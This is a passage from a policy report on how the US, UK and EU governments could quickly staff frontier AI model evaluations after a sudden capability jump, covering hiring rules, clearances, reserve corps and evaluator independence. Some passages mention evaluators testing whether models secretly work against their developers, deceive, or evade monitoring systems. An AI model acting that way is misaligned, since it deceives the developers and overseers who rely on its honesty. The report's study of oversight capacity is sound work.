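| IPA assignment | Staff of universities, FFRDCs, governments and some nonprofits | Typically 3 to 6 months | From the lender, the agency or both | Most work, but no supervision of federal staff | 2 years, plus up to 2 more |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone with the expertise | Possibly quick, but needs internal review | Up to about $625 a day in 2025, or none | Not the work of regular staff; no supervision | Usually 1 year at a time; none if intermittent |
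| Schedule A, critical need | Anyone suitable | Perhaps days to two weeks | Normal federal scale | Any critical work | 30 days, plus up to 30 more |
| Schedule A, faculty | Faculty of accredited colleges and universities | Usually weeks or months | Normal federal scale | Scientific, professional or analytical | 130 working days a year |
| Direct hire | Anyone who meets the job's requirements | Days in rare cases, usually longer | The agency's own scale | Any work in the job description | Up to 4 years in CAISI's notice |

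### Security clearances

Legally appointed experts still need a security clearance to see classified information. A Secret clearance takes several months on average, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material takes at least six months and often a year or more. Investigators interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours and colleagues. A first Top Secret clearance costs the agency more than $5,000.

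An agency can shorten the wait for a security clearance by granting an interim one. It reviews the applicant's paperwork and, if nothing worrying turns up, lets the person start while the investigation continues. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that this can save several months, and one said that the Defense Department had begun issuing interim clearances within days or weeks. But some agencies restrict what an interim clearance holder can see so tightly that the person can do little useful work.

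People who already have a clearance may also face a delay. Agencies are supposed to accept one another's clearances, but they interpret the standards differently, and a transfer can take weeks or months. An FFRDC researcher with a clearance for one department might therefore be unable to start classified work at another right away.

Only US citizens can hold a security clearance, though agencies can sometimes give a non-citizen limited access to classified information. Schedule A also lets agencies hire non-citizens when no qualified citizen is available, normally with OPM's approval, but CAISI takes only citizens.

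Past drug use also excludes some people. The Institute for Law & AI reported in 2025 that using illegal drugs within a year of applying often disqualified a person. This included marijuana, even in states that had legalised it. The national guidelines set no fixed period, so some agencies accept almost no past use while others overlook use from several years ago. Agencies sometimes grant waivers to people they badly need, but the law forbids waivers for addicts and people who still use drugs illegally.

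Outsiders need no clearance to run public benchmarks on a commercial model, attack its safeguards, work on elicitation or read the logs. NIST's job notice for an evaluator on CAISI's Frontier Assessment team is good evidence of this. It requires a drug test and a financial disclosure form but lists no clearance, although the job includes testing American and foreign models and helping other teams study cyber, biological and chemical risks.

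Evaluators would need a security clearance to compare a model's answers with classified weapons research, read intelligence about who is misusing the model, or work on the classified hacking tests that the president ordered in June 2026. An agency could limit outsiders to unclassified work, but that would weaken the assessment somewhat. If a model's answer alarmed the government's weapons specialists, they might be unable to tell the testers why, and the testers would have to guess what to try next.

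### A call-up from day 0 to day 14

Suppose a jump happens on a Monday (day 0) and CAISSI wants to bring in two outside experts. One is a professor of computer science, and the other has worked for a year at a nonprofit evaluator. Both are US citizens who own no shares in AI companies, and neither has a clearance unless the government arranged one in advance. The timings are rough estimates based on the rules above.

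| Day | Professor, no preparation | Nonprofit employee, no preparation | Both, with papers signed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | CAISSI looks for suitable people | CAISSI looks for suitable people | CAISSI calls both |
| 1 to 3 | She agrees and asks for leave; officials choose the 30-day rule | He agrees; CAISSI and his employer discuss an IPA assignment | Ethics officials check for new conflicts; testing starts on day 2 |
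| 4 to 7 | She fills in ethics and background forms | CAISSI checks the nonprofit's eligibility; lawyers exchange drafts | Testing continues |
| 8 to 14 | Her appointment begins; she waits for a computer and accounts | The agreement may be ready to sign | Each has worked nine days by the end of day 14 |

The professor's timetable without advance preparation is optimistic. Agencies normally take a few weeks to issue computers, badges and accounts, so even with priority treatment she might do only a day or two of testing by day 14. The nonprofit employee would probably do none. CAISSI could also appoint him under the 30-day rule, which would put him on roughly her timetable, but it would then have to pay him, and he would want his employer to promise that his job was safe. Neither would have a full clearance within the two weeks, and they would need luck to get an interim one.

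In the prepared version, CAISSI had appointed the professor months earlier under the faculty rule, with an intermittent schedule. It had also signed an IPA agreement with the nonprofit for as-needed work. Both had gone through vetting and training and had working accounts. CAISSI would have needed to start at least six months before the jump, and probably earlier if it wanted Top Secret clearances. The nine days of testing would use little of the professor's yearly allowance of 130 days.

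The nonprofit could still end its agreement on day 0, perhaps because it wanted him for its own study of the new model. The professor's appointment doesn't depend on an agreement with her university, so the university couldn't cancel it, but her dean could refuse to let her miss two weeks of teaching. Signed papers remove most of the government's own delays but don't guarantee that an employer will release someone, so CAISSI would need to sign up more people than it expected to use.

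### The United Kingdom

A 2010 law normally requires British departments to fill civil service posts on merit through open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, allows exceptions for short-term needs. Departments can appoint people for up to two years without a competition, and they can bring people in on secondment.

A secondee stays employed by their current employer, and the department and the employer agree who pays. Secondment is like an IPA assignment, except that the employer can be a company. UK AISI could therefore borrow an engineer from an AI company without a new law, if it could deal with the conflict of interest. A fixed-term appointment makes the person a civil servant and suits someone who can leave their job for a year better than someone who wants to return in a fortnight.

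Everyone who joins a department has a basic check of identity, right to work, job history and criminal record, which is enough for most unclassified testing. Regular access to secret material requires a Security Check, which also covers the person's finances and security records. Frequent, unsupervised access to top secret material requires Developed Vetting, which includes a long interview about the person's private life. A Security Check usually takes weeks and Developed Vetting months, so a British team that needed top secret access would face much the same delay as an American one.

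Britain is more flexible about nationality. Some posts are open only to British citizens, but a foreigner can often obtain a Security Check after living in the country for long enough, typically five years. This matters because many researchers in the field are foreign, but it helps only those who already live in Britain, since a department can't speed up years of residence.

### The European Union

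The European Commission, whose AI Office supervises the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, has three main ways to take on temporary staff. The closest to an IPA assignment is the seconded national expert, usually an official on loan from a member state. The home employer keeps paying the salary, and the Commission adds an allowance. Universities and non-profit research organisations can sometimes lend people too, but companies can't. These secondments normally last at least six months, so they suit a planned expansion of the AI Office better than a two-week call-up.

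Special advisers are a better match. The EU's staff rules let an institution engage, either regularly or for a set period, someone with special qualifications who also has another job. The Commission could sign a contract with a professor in advance and pay her only for the days she worked. It has mostly used special advisers to advise commissioners, so it would need to adapt the role for people who run tests.

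The Commission can also employ contract staff for a fixed period. They can do the AI Office's everyday technical work, but they go through a selection process first, so this route is more like direct hire than a surge.

The AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, without employing them, to evaluate a model on its behalf. They would still need security clearance to see EU information classified as confidential or above. Each expert's own member state does the vetting, so a team from five countries could depend on five national authorities, each with its own queue.

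### Proposals for new hiring powers

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, 2026) proposes a "Highly Qualified AI Experts" authority, modeled on a power the Defense Department has had since 2003. Agency heads or their chief AI officers could each hire up to 20 AI experts without following the usual hiring rules, and could pay them more than the normal scale allows. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood work for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration.

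Twenty people would roughly double the staff CAISI had in late 2025, though the centre might have to share them with the rest of the Commerce Department. Higher pay would clearly help permanent recruitment, since most federal salaries stopped at $195,200 in 2025, while Salvador and colleagues put median pay for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000. Pay would matter less in a two-week surge, because many outsiders could keep their ordinary salaries. The proposal also wouldn't change the wait for a clearance. The same paper suggests a part-time reserve, which would address that wait more directly.

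The Institute for Law & AI wants Congress to create a hiring power specifically for AI emergencies. Congress often creates hiring powers in a sentence or two of the yearly defence bill, and once let the State Department appoint up to 25 cyber specialists that way. With a single power, hiring officials would not have to compare several old ones during a crisis. The new power could also remove the ban on company experts doing the work of regular staff, which is the biggest legal obstacle to using them at CAISSI for longer than 60 days.

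OPM could get much of the same benefit sooner by adding an entry for AI to Schedule A, as it did for COVID-19. It couldn't raise pay limits without Congress, but a short emergency assignment may not require higher pay. This looks like the most practical proposal, provided agencies use the new entry to appoint people before an emergency.

Both groups also want more agencies to borrow staff from companies. The Defense Department already can, through an exchange programme that Congress approved in the defence bill for 2017. Extending the programme to other agencies would let them borrow the people who know the newest models best, but it would also put employees of AI companies inside agencies that may restrict their employers' products. The Institute for Law & AI suggests shorter assignments, reports to Congress, and a ban on borrowed staff making policy.

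It would be safer for Congress to limit the tasks that borrowed staff can do than to allow borrowing only during a declared emergency. The institute warns that an emergency-only rule would prevent agencies from recruiting people beforehand, and that agencies tend to stretch the meaning of "emergency" once a power depends on it. A limit on tasks would let an agency finish the paperwork early.

The institute proposes a fast track for AI specialists' security clearances, with money for more investigators, and more consistent rules on past drug use. The fast track would help most if agencies also agreed on what an interim clearance allows. Otherwise, an evaluator could get an interim clearance in a week and still be unable to open the files during the second week.

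## Would a reserve of pre-cleared experts work?

With a reserve corps, the government would complete the paperwork for many experts before it needed them. The AI National Security Strategic Reserve, which the White House ordered in 2026, would still need months to clear its first members. The best evidence on how such a reserve might perform comes from older reserves for disasters and cyberattacks, which have a mixed record.

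### The National AI Reserve Corps

The most detailed design is the National AI Reserve Corps, which O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2025. It was one of their six recommendations for finding AI experts in a crisis, and the only one they thought might be enough by itself. The corps would draw on companies, universities, nonprofits, FFRDCs and independent researchers.

A new office inside a federal agency would run the reserve, perhaps under a National AI Incident Coordinator. The office would choose people for skills the government lacks and start their security clearances as soon as it accepted them. Reservists would keep working for their usual employers. In an emergency, agencies would ask the office for help, and it would decide whom to send.

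While on duty, reservists would be special government employees, a legal status for people expected to serve at most 130 days in a year. They would earn normal federal pay unless Congress allowed more. The Institute for Law & AI, which co-wrote the proposal, wants their regular employers to make up the difference in pay, including by continuing to award shares. That would help recruitment but make conflicts of interest harder to manage. Reservists would also get job protection like that of military reservists.

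The office would hold exercises perhaps twice a year. Reservists and federal agencies would work through a simulated crisis, then discuss what went wrong. To reduce travel, the exercises could take place alongside big AI conferences, which many reservists would be attending anyway. But at least some of the practice would involve classified material and would have to happen at a secure site.

Congress could create the corps by law, but the president could probably start it sooner with a new OPM hiring rule. The proposal gives no target size or budget.

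### Which agency should run it?

The Institute for Law & AI compares four possible homes for the corps without choosing one.

| Home | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Prestige; has housed technology teams before | Few staff to run operations; a new president may lose interest |
| Energy Department | Many scientists; long experience of working with universities and industry | Emergency response is not its main job |
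| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Legal duties in emergencies and cyberdefence; experience with surge staff | Busy with other priorities; poor reputation among some AI researchers |
| NIST | CAISSI understands the risks and knows whom to call | CAISSI is small, overloaded and has little experience of crises |

Several researchers at frontier AI companies told interviewers that they would be less willing to serve in a DHS programme, and that their colleagues would probably feel the same. They cited the department's reputation for bureaucracy and their objections to some of its work. These few interviews may not represent the field, but it is so small that losing even a dozen people would hurt the reserve.

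The institute had many kinds of AI emergency in mind, and an emergency-management department would suit some of them. NIST looks better for assessing a new model, since reservists would use CAISI's tests and work beside its evaluators. But CAISI, with 20 or 30 people, could not also manage clearances, pay and exercises, so NIST would need extra staff for the corps. The Energy Department could lend secure rooms at its National Laboratories.

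### Tech Force and the proposed Tech Force Reserve

The America First Policy Institute has proposed a Tech Force Reserve, whose members would also serve up to 130 days a year without leaving their jobs. Salvador and colleagues want the Defense Department to try it first, with $100 million from Congress for pay and clearances. The Defense Secretary could start a smaller version under existing law.

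The $100 million is ten times CAISSI's regular annual budget. Leaving aside overheads, it would pay for about 970 people to work all 130 days at the top ordinary federal salary, with a new Top Secret clearance for each. A budget that size suggests steady part-time work more than rare emergencies, and the proposal ties the pilot to the Pentagon's own use of AI. Members would already have clearances when a jump came, which would help greatly, but many of them might be better at installing AI systems than at testing dangerous ones.

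The US Tech Force places technologists, mostly early in their careers, in full-time government jobs for two years, so it is not a reserve. OPM launched the programme in December 2025 and hoped to have 1,000 people, possibly by the end of March. That was ambitious, since the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge had hired only about 250 people, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported 180 to 200 hires, of whom 10 had started work.

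About 500 Tech Force engineers were working by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Salvador and colleagues count more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month, so a lack of interest can't explain the delay. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained about lengthy onboarding, the stage at which new staff get badges, computers and accounts. A reserve could face similar delays if it cleared its members in advance but left onboarding until the emergency.

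Tech Force may become more useful for AI work. Jamison (2026) reported in *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* that the Defense Department and OPM started a branch called War Force in June to recruit hundreds of engineers with AI and data skills. People who leave after two years would be natural reservists because they would already know how an agency works. But Congress may prefer to keep them, and a House bill described by Newhouse (2026) in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* would make it easier for them to stay.

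### The Surge Capacity Force

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, has a civilian reserve called the Surge Capacity Force, which Congress authorised in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. Federal employees volunteer to help after a disaster for up to 45 days, while their own agencies keep paying their salaries. They are meant to deploy within 48 hours.

The DHS inspector general audited the force in *FEMA Needs to Effectively Designate Volunteers and Manage the Surge Capacity Force* (2020). Later figures come from GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* and *FEMA Workforce* (2026).

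| Year | Volunteers | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | More than 1,100 activated | Hurricane Sandy; DHS staff only |
| 2017 | 4,063 activated | Three hurricanes and California wildfires; 1,323 volunteers came from 34 agencies outside DHS |
| 2024 | About 1,290 activated | Hurricanes Helene and Milton |
| 2025 | 600 expected to be available | Staff cuts at the agencies that lend people |
| 2026 | About 240 expected to be available | Same cause likely |

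The 2012 call-up went fairly well, and FEMA was ready to deploy DHS staff quickly. In 2017 it again had a list of DHS volunteers, but it had no list for other agencies and no firm promise from any of them to take part. DHS OIG found that many officials at those agencies had never heard of the force until FEMA asked them for people. FEMA then fell so far behind that it waived the training volunteers were supposed to complete before they left.

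Thirteen days after DHS opened its volunteer hurricane response force to all federal agencies, 906 people from outside the department had registered but only 239 had deployed (Giaritelli, 2017, *DHS has deployed 239 federal volunteers to help FEMA in hurricane-affected regions*). Volunteers were supposed to be available within 48 hours, to have already had a background investigation, and to have their supervisor's approval (Washington Examiner, *DHS asks all federal agencies to volunteer for hurricane response team*). Some may have been waiting only because FEMA did not need them yet. Still, deploying AI reservists would be harder because most of them, unlike these volunteers, would not already work for the government.

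It would also be much smaller. One official could call 80 evaluators in a day, and keeping an up-to-date list of them should not be difficult, so the worst failure of 2017 is one of the easiest to avoid.

Nobody knows how good the volunteers' work was. FEMA had no formal way to collect feedback, and counted the force as a success if it supplied as many people as FEMA's teams had requested. An AI reserve could easily make the same mistake by reporting only how many experts it sent and how fast. Officials would learn more by recording what the reservists found that the permanent team had missed.

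In 2024 FEMA sent out staff without full training, including some of its own employees who normally manage grants. GAO reports that less experienced staff often had to pass survivors' applications to experienced colleagues, which gave those colleagues more work and slowed the process. Reservists who had never used CAISI's test environment would add to its evaluators' work in the same way.

The fall to 240 volunteers shows how much a reserve depends on the organisations that lend it staff. FEMA had planned to fill its own gaps with borrowed staff in 2025, but the lending agencies were losing people too. According to GAO, a revision of the force's procedures guide was under way in September 2025 and still unfinished in April 2026.

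### Cyber reserves in Estonia and Britain

Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit is closer to what an AI reserve would be, because its members are specialists with ordinary jobs. Estonia founded it in 2011 so that volunteer experts could work together to protect the country's digital services, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Cyber security*. The unit belongs to the Defence League, a voluntary military organisation with its own headquarters and ranks. In an early profile, DW counted 94 members, 48 in Tallinn and 46 in Tartu.

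The main advantage of Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit may be that its members know one another. *The Cyber Defence Unit of the Estonian Defence League* (Kaska, Osula and Stinissen, 2013) traces the unit to long cooperation between public and private specialists, so the state was organising a network that already existed. Frontier AI evaluation is also a small field, and many people in it have probably met. According to the Estonian Defence League, Estonians who live abroad can take part online. An AI reserve could also let members abroad help with unclassified tests online.

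Good evidence on how the unit performs in an emergency is harder to find. The most relevant study is Koppelmann's 2022 master's thesis, *Estonian Defence League's Cyber Defence Unit Enhancing Vital Service Providers' Cyber Security*. It uses interviews and planning documents to compare what providers of vital services would need during a major cyber incident with what the unit could offer. The unit's offer did not fully match those needs, and Koppelmann suggested changes to its plans. Even volunteers who trust each other can prepare for the wrong job if they don't ask the people they are supposed to help.

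Britain put its cyber volunteers inside the armed forces. In 2013 the government announced a Joint Cyber Reserve and said it would recruit hundreds of computer experts, including people with no military experience, to work part-time alongside regular forces. Much military cyber work is secret, so outsiders can't easily judge the results.

One benefit of the British approach is that the ordinary law on military reservists already protects members' jobs when the state calls them up. But an employer can ask to delay or cancel a call-up if losing the person would seriously harm the business. An AI company would have a strong case for a delay or cancellation in the week after a capability jump.

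### Would employers let their people go?

The most serious objection to an AI reserve is that a jump in AI capability makes evaluators more valuable to every AI company just when the government needs them. A hurricane in Florida, by contrast, does not make an accountant in Denver more valuable to her agency.

Job protection helps with part of the problem. US law generally gives military reservists the right to return to their jobs, and in 2022 Congress extended this right to FEMA's own on-call reservists, who are separate from the Surge Capacity Force. A similar law for AI reservists would stop a company from dismissing someone for serving. It would do less for an engineer who wanted to stay and help her colleagues, or who worried about her next promotion.

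The Institute for Law & AI suggests rewards for employers, such as tax breaks, public recognition and the chance for some staff to gain clearances. It also points out that a company whose model was involved in a crisis might be eager to join the response, since that could limit damage to its reputation. That eagerness would be a good reason to restrict its staff's role.

The corps could also sign up more people than it needs. Suppose CAISI wants 20 reservists within two weeks. In 2017, about a quarter of the registered volunteers from outside DHS had deployed after 13 days. At that rate, the corps would need about 76 members. In the earlier example, 164 of the 1,000 qualified people in the United States were citizens without a disqualifying financial interest, so the corps would have to enrol nearly half of them. If good preparation raised the response rate to one half, 40 members would be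 enough, or about a quarter of the eligible people. These figures rest on rough assumptions, but they suggest that the government should aim for a few dozen good evaluators before trying to recruit hundreds.

The corps should get the employer's consent when a person joins. The agreement could set how many days a year the person would serve and limit how many people the corps may take from one organisation at a time. METR or Apollo Research, for example, could hardly spare five evaluators at once.

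### Would the reserve still be ready after two quiet years?

Reservists would spend the rest of the year working on AI, so their technical skills should last better than those of most people in government. The corps' information about them could still go out of date. Someone who joined as an evaluator might have become a manager since, or moved to a company with a stake in the result. FEMA has had this problem with its regular workforce. GAO's *FEMA Disaster Workforce* lists difficulties that field officials had because FEMA's records of who was qualified were unreliable. The corps would learn more from giving reservists a short practical test on a recent model every year than from reading their CVs.

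Accounts expire too, and the government's test software will change. Participating agencies can also forget what they agreed to do. The Surge Capacity Force's plan for using volunteers from across the government dated from 2010, but FEMA did not try it until 2017, and by then many of the agencies involved did not know the plan existed.

Former officials told the Institute for Law & AI that civilian reserves are especially likely to coordinate poorly, because members come from different institutions and have rarely worked together. Members may not know who is in charge or what the agency expects of them. Two exercises a year would help, though busy members may skip them if the scenarios seem artificial.

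Regular use would probably keep the corps better prepared than exercises alone. If CAISSI called up five different reservists for each of the four rapid evaluations planned for fiscal 2027, 20 people would practise with the real tools and team that year. The permanent evaluators would practise supervising newcomers, and CAISSI would find out which employers actually release their staff when asked.

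## Can independent evaluators and academics be kept on call?

As well as recruiting individual experts into a reserve corps, a government can sign a retainer with the organisation they work for and let it decide whom to send. Governments have long bought hurricane relief this way, and the European Union recently started buying help with cyberattacks in the same way. There is little public sign of such a contract for AI evaluation.

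### How an advance contract works

The agency and the evaluator first sign terms on matters that take time to negotiate, such as prices, confidentiality and the kinds of work the agency may request. The government then vets the evaluator's staff and gives them badges and accounts. In a crisis, the agency sends a short task order describing the job, and work begins under those terms.

US agencies often use an "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contract, which guarantees the supplier a minimum amount of work and leaves the rest open. Several suppliers can hold such contracts at once and compete for each order. The Institute for Law & AI reports that these contracts generally take several months or more to set up. Experts told the institute that each order then takes weeks, or one to two months at worst. That is much faster than choosing a supplier from scratch, which can take up to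 two years, but still too slow for officials who need an assessment next week. They would also need a standing order, so that they could start the work with a phone call.

The institute also suggests "zero-hour" contracts, under which experts stay on call and bill only for the hours they work. These cost almost nothing in quiet years. But an evaluator that isn't paid to wait has no reason to keep anyone free, and it will get plenty of other offers when a capability jump happens. An agency that paid a standing fee could require the evaluator to keep a set number of people available.

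The fee need not be large. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs $350,000 a year, which is roughly $1,500 per working day. At that rate, ten evaluators would cost about $225,000 for two weeks of emergency work and a week of practice. Even at twice that rate, they would cost less than 5% of CAISSI's regular budget.

Agencies may also be able to redirect contractors they already pay, who have clearances and know the government's systems. One expert told the institute that many contracts, especially with intelligence agencies, let the agency change the focus of the work if its mission requires it. But the institute doubts that existing contracts cover the right skills. Alliant 2, for example, is a government-wide contract that includes AI but seems to be mainly for improving agencies' everyday computing. The institute recommends that agencies find out now which contractors employ AI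 security experts, and add a crisis clause to new contracts that involve these experts.

### Contracts signed during the crisis

A US agency with no contract in place can skip full competition and the public notice if a contracting officer finds an "unusual and compelling urgency". A losing competitor's protest would normally halt the work, but it doesn't in this case. However, a lack of advance planning is not a legal reason to avoid competition. An agency surprised by a new model could point to the danger, but a cautious lawyer might ask why it hadn't signed a contract after Claude Mythos.

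Some agencies can use "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most procurement rules. The government used them during the COVID-19 pandemic to develop vaccines and treatments. They are poorly suited to bringing in a surge of evaluators because they are generally for research and prototypes, not for buying services. The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments can sign them, but the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, can't. They can also take longer to arrange than ordinary contracts because the two sides have to negotiate every term. An agency might still use one between emergencies, perhaps to pay for a new kind of test range.

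Contractors may not do "inherently governmental" work, which means using discretion on the government's behalf, under any contract. They can run tests, report the results and give advice, but they can't direct federal employees, and an official has to decide whether to restrict the model. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that emergency AI work would probably be allowed but might be close enough to inherently governmental work to require extra supervision. The agency would then need staff who could check the contractor's findings and work out alternatives. If nobody in the agency understood the tests, officials would adopt the contractor's conclusion, which is what the rule is meant to prevent. A retainer is therefore most useful to an agency that already has some evaluators on staff.

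### Hurricanes and cyberattacks

FEMA has the longest experience with advance contracts. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress told it to arrange them before disasters. According to GAO, FEMA and the Army Corps of Engineers had committed about $4.5 billion through these contracts by the end of May 2018 in response to the three big hurricanes and the California wildfires of 2017.

GAO also found that FEMA's strategy for these contracts was out of date and that its guidance left staff unsure when to use them. FEMA had an advance contract for tarpaulins in 2017 but did not make full use of it. After Hurricane Maria, it gave a newly founded Florida company more than $30 million in contracts for tarpaulins and plastic sheeting, then cancelled them when the company failed to deliver. An agency that hired an unfamiliar AI evaluator in a hurry would take a similar risk, and might take longer to notice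 the failure than FEMA did, because a weak evaluation that finds no danger looks much like a good one.

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is a closer model because it supplies skilled people. Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025, private security companies commit in advance to help with major cyberattacks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the reserve with €36 million over three years, which would be about €440,000 a year per member state if shared equally. A country that asks for help should get an answer within 48 hours, though the companies may start work later.

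The EU can use the companies' unused emergency services for prevention, such as training or testing a hospital's defences. An AI retainer could work the same way. In a year without a capability jump, the evaluators could spend their paid days building new tests with the permanent team, which would also teach them its systems. The Cybersecurity Reserve is still too new for anyone to judge how well it works under pressure.

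### What governments have signed so far

Britain has bought outside help since it began testing frontier models. In 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became UK AISI, worked with Apollo Research, RAND and the group now called METR. UK AISI also pays for academic research. In 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000, and started the Alignment Project with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. These grants pay for particular research projects over months or years. They don't require academics to test a new model at short notice, but UK AISI does learn from them whose work is good.

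In July 2025 the EU's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help over three years. The work includes building tests and covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of human control. The contracts could give the office familiar suppliers for most of the questions a capability jump would raise.

CAISI has research agreements with two outside organisations. One is OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software that lets organisations run computations together without showing each other their data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced that agreement, which ExecutiveGov dates to March 2026. The software might eventually let a government test a company's model with questions that the company never sees.

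The other agreement is with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the agreement's first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. The questions are realistic, and their answers could help with either useful or harmful work. Scale tried them on about 30 frontier models, which usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a dangerous use. DualChem would be useful to have ready for an emergency because Scale has not released the questions, so developers can't train their models on them.

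Scale and the government took 20 months to publish the benchmark after announcing their partnership in February 2025. Agreements of this type let a federal laboratory share staff and equipment with a partner but not pay it, so CAISI could not use one to buy two weeks of emergency testing. Meta also bought about 49% of Scale in 2025, which would make Scale an awkward choice for assessing a Meta model.

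The published descriptions of these British, European and American arrangements mention no clause requiring evaluators to help in a crisis. The full contracts may contain unpublished terms, but as far as outsiders can tell, each evaluator could decline a request because it was busy.

### FFRDCs as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint some federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors under the presidential order of June 2026. It names parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

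The order has the director of the NSA both set the classified standard for dangerous hacking ability and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no qualified outsider would catch the agency's mistakes. Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) could check the NSA's work because they have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government officials would still make the final decision.

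The proposal acknowledges that another layer of assessment takes time. The delay may be acceptable under the order, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with such a model before its first release to selected partners. After an unexpected jump, FFRDC staff would be more useful testing the model alongside government evaluators than reviewing the results afterwards. CAISSI might not need the Pentagon's help to reach such staff, since NIST has sponsored a cybersecurity FFRDC run by MITRE since 2014.

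FFRDCs depend on federal funding, so they are less independent of the government than of the companies. An assessor might hesitate to tell its sponsor that the official standard was wrong, which makes FFRDCs better placed to check a company's claims than the NSA's.

### How independent are the independent evaluators?

METR and Apollo Research know frontier models well but have grown closer to the companies that build them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money.

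The six METR employees on the team use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

That power has already limited what an evaluator could publish. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, so readers at least know that they have to take much of the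 assessment on trust.

Anthropic had to cut less from an earlier study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of the terms, and Mowshowitz quotes others.

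| Evaluator and company | Team or length | What it examines | A limit on what it can tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks from Anthropic's models and their use inside the company | Anthropic decides what falls into the agreed categories of sensitive information |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Bad behaviour in one large training run; the systems that watch for it | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
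| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers | It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or separate proof, to publish what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | How models work internally | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

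OpenAI may not censor Apollo's findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI provides the computing power and approves the staff. Goodfire is the least independent of the four. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

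Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

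*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues more broadly that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and depends on access that the company can withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks many of these ties would disqualify a financial auditor.

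He is right that a company shouldn't rely on its friends to restrain it. A government surge is different because officials would choose the evaluators and make the final decision. In a field this small, a rule against all social ties might exclude most of the people who know how to do the work. A more practical rule would make evaluators declare their ties, keep them away from companies where they have close ones, and pair them with FFRDC staff who have none. The harder problem is that an evaluator who gives the government damaging findings about a company may lose access to that company's next model.

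The Federation of American Scientists wants to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from participating companies, and assign auditors to them. The clearinghouse could also keep a list of which auditors were available and which developers they had worked for, information an agency would need on the first day of a crisis.

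### Could the same people help a government?

An evaluator already working inside a company has a big head start in assessing a capability jump. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses too much, because some of the worst risks may appear during training or internal use. An evaluator who has spent months at the company may know when the ability first appeared and which safeguards have failed before, while an outsider who arrives after the jump sees only the finished model.

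But evaluators may not be free to pass this on. Transluce's published terms cover what it can tell the public and OpenAI's board, but don't mention governments. Transluce's complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. If officials asked Transluce about an unreleased model, it would probably have to consult its lawyers before answering. A clause that let evaluators brief a named agency in confidence would avoid this delay. Companies have some reason to accept one, since they worry more about rivals reading their secrets than about a few cleared officials doing so.

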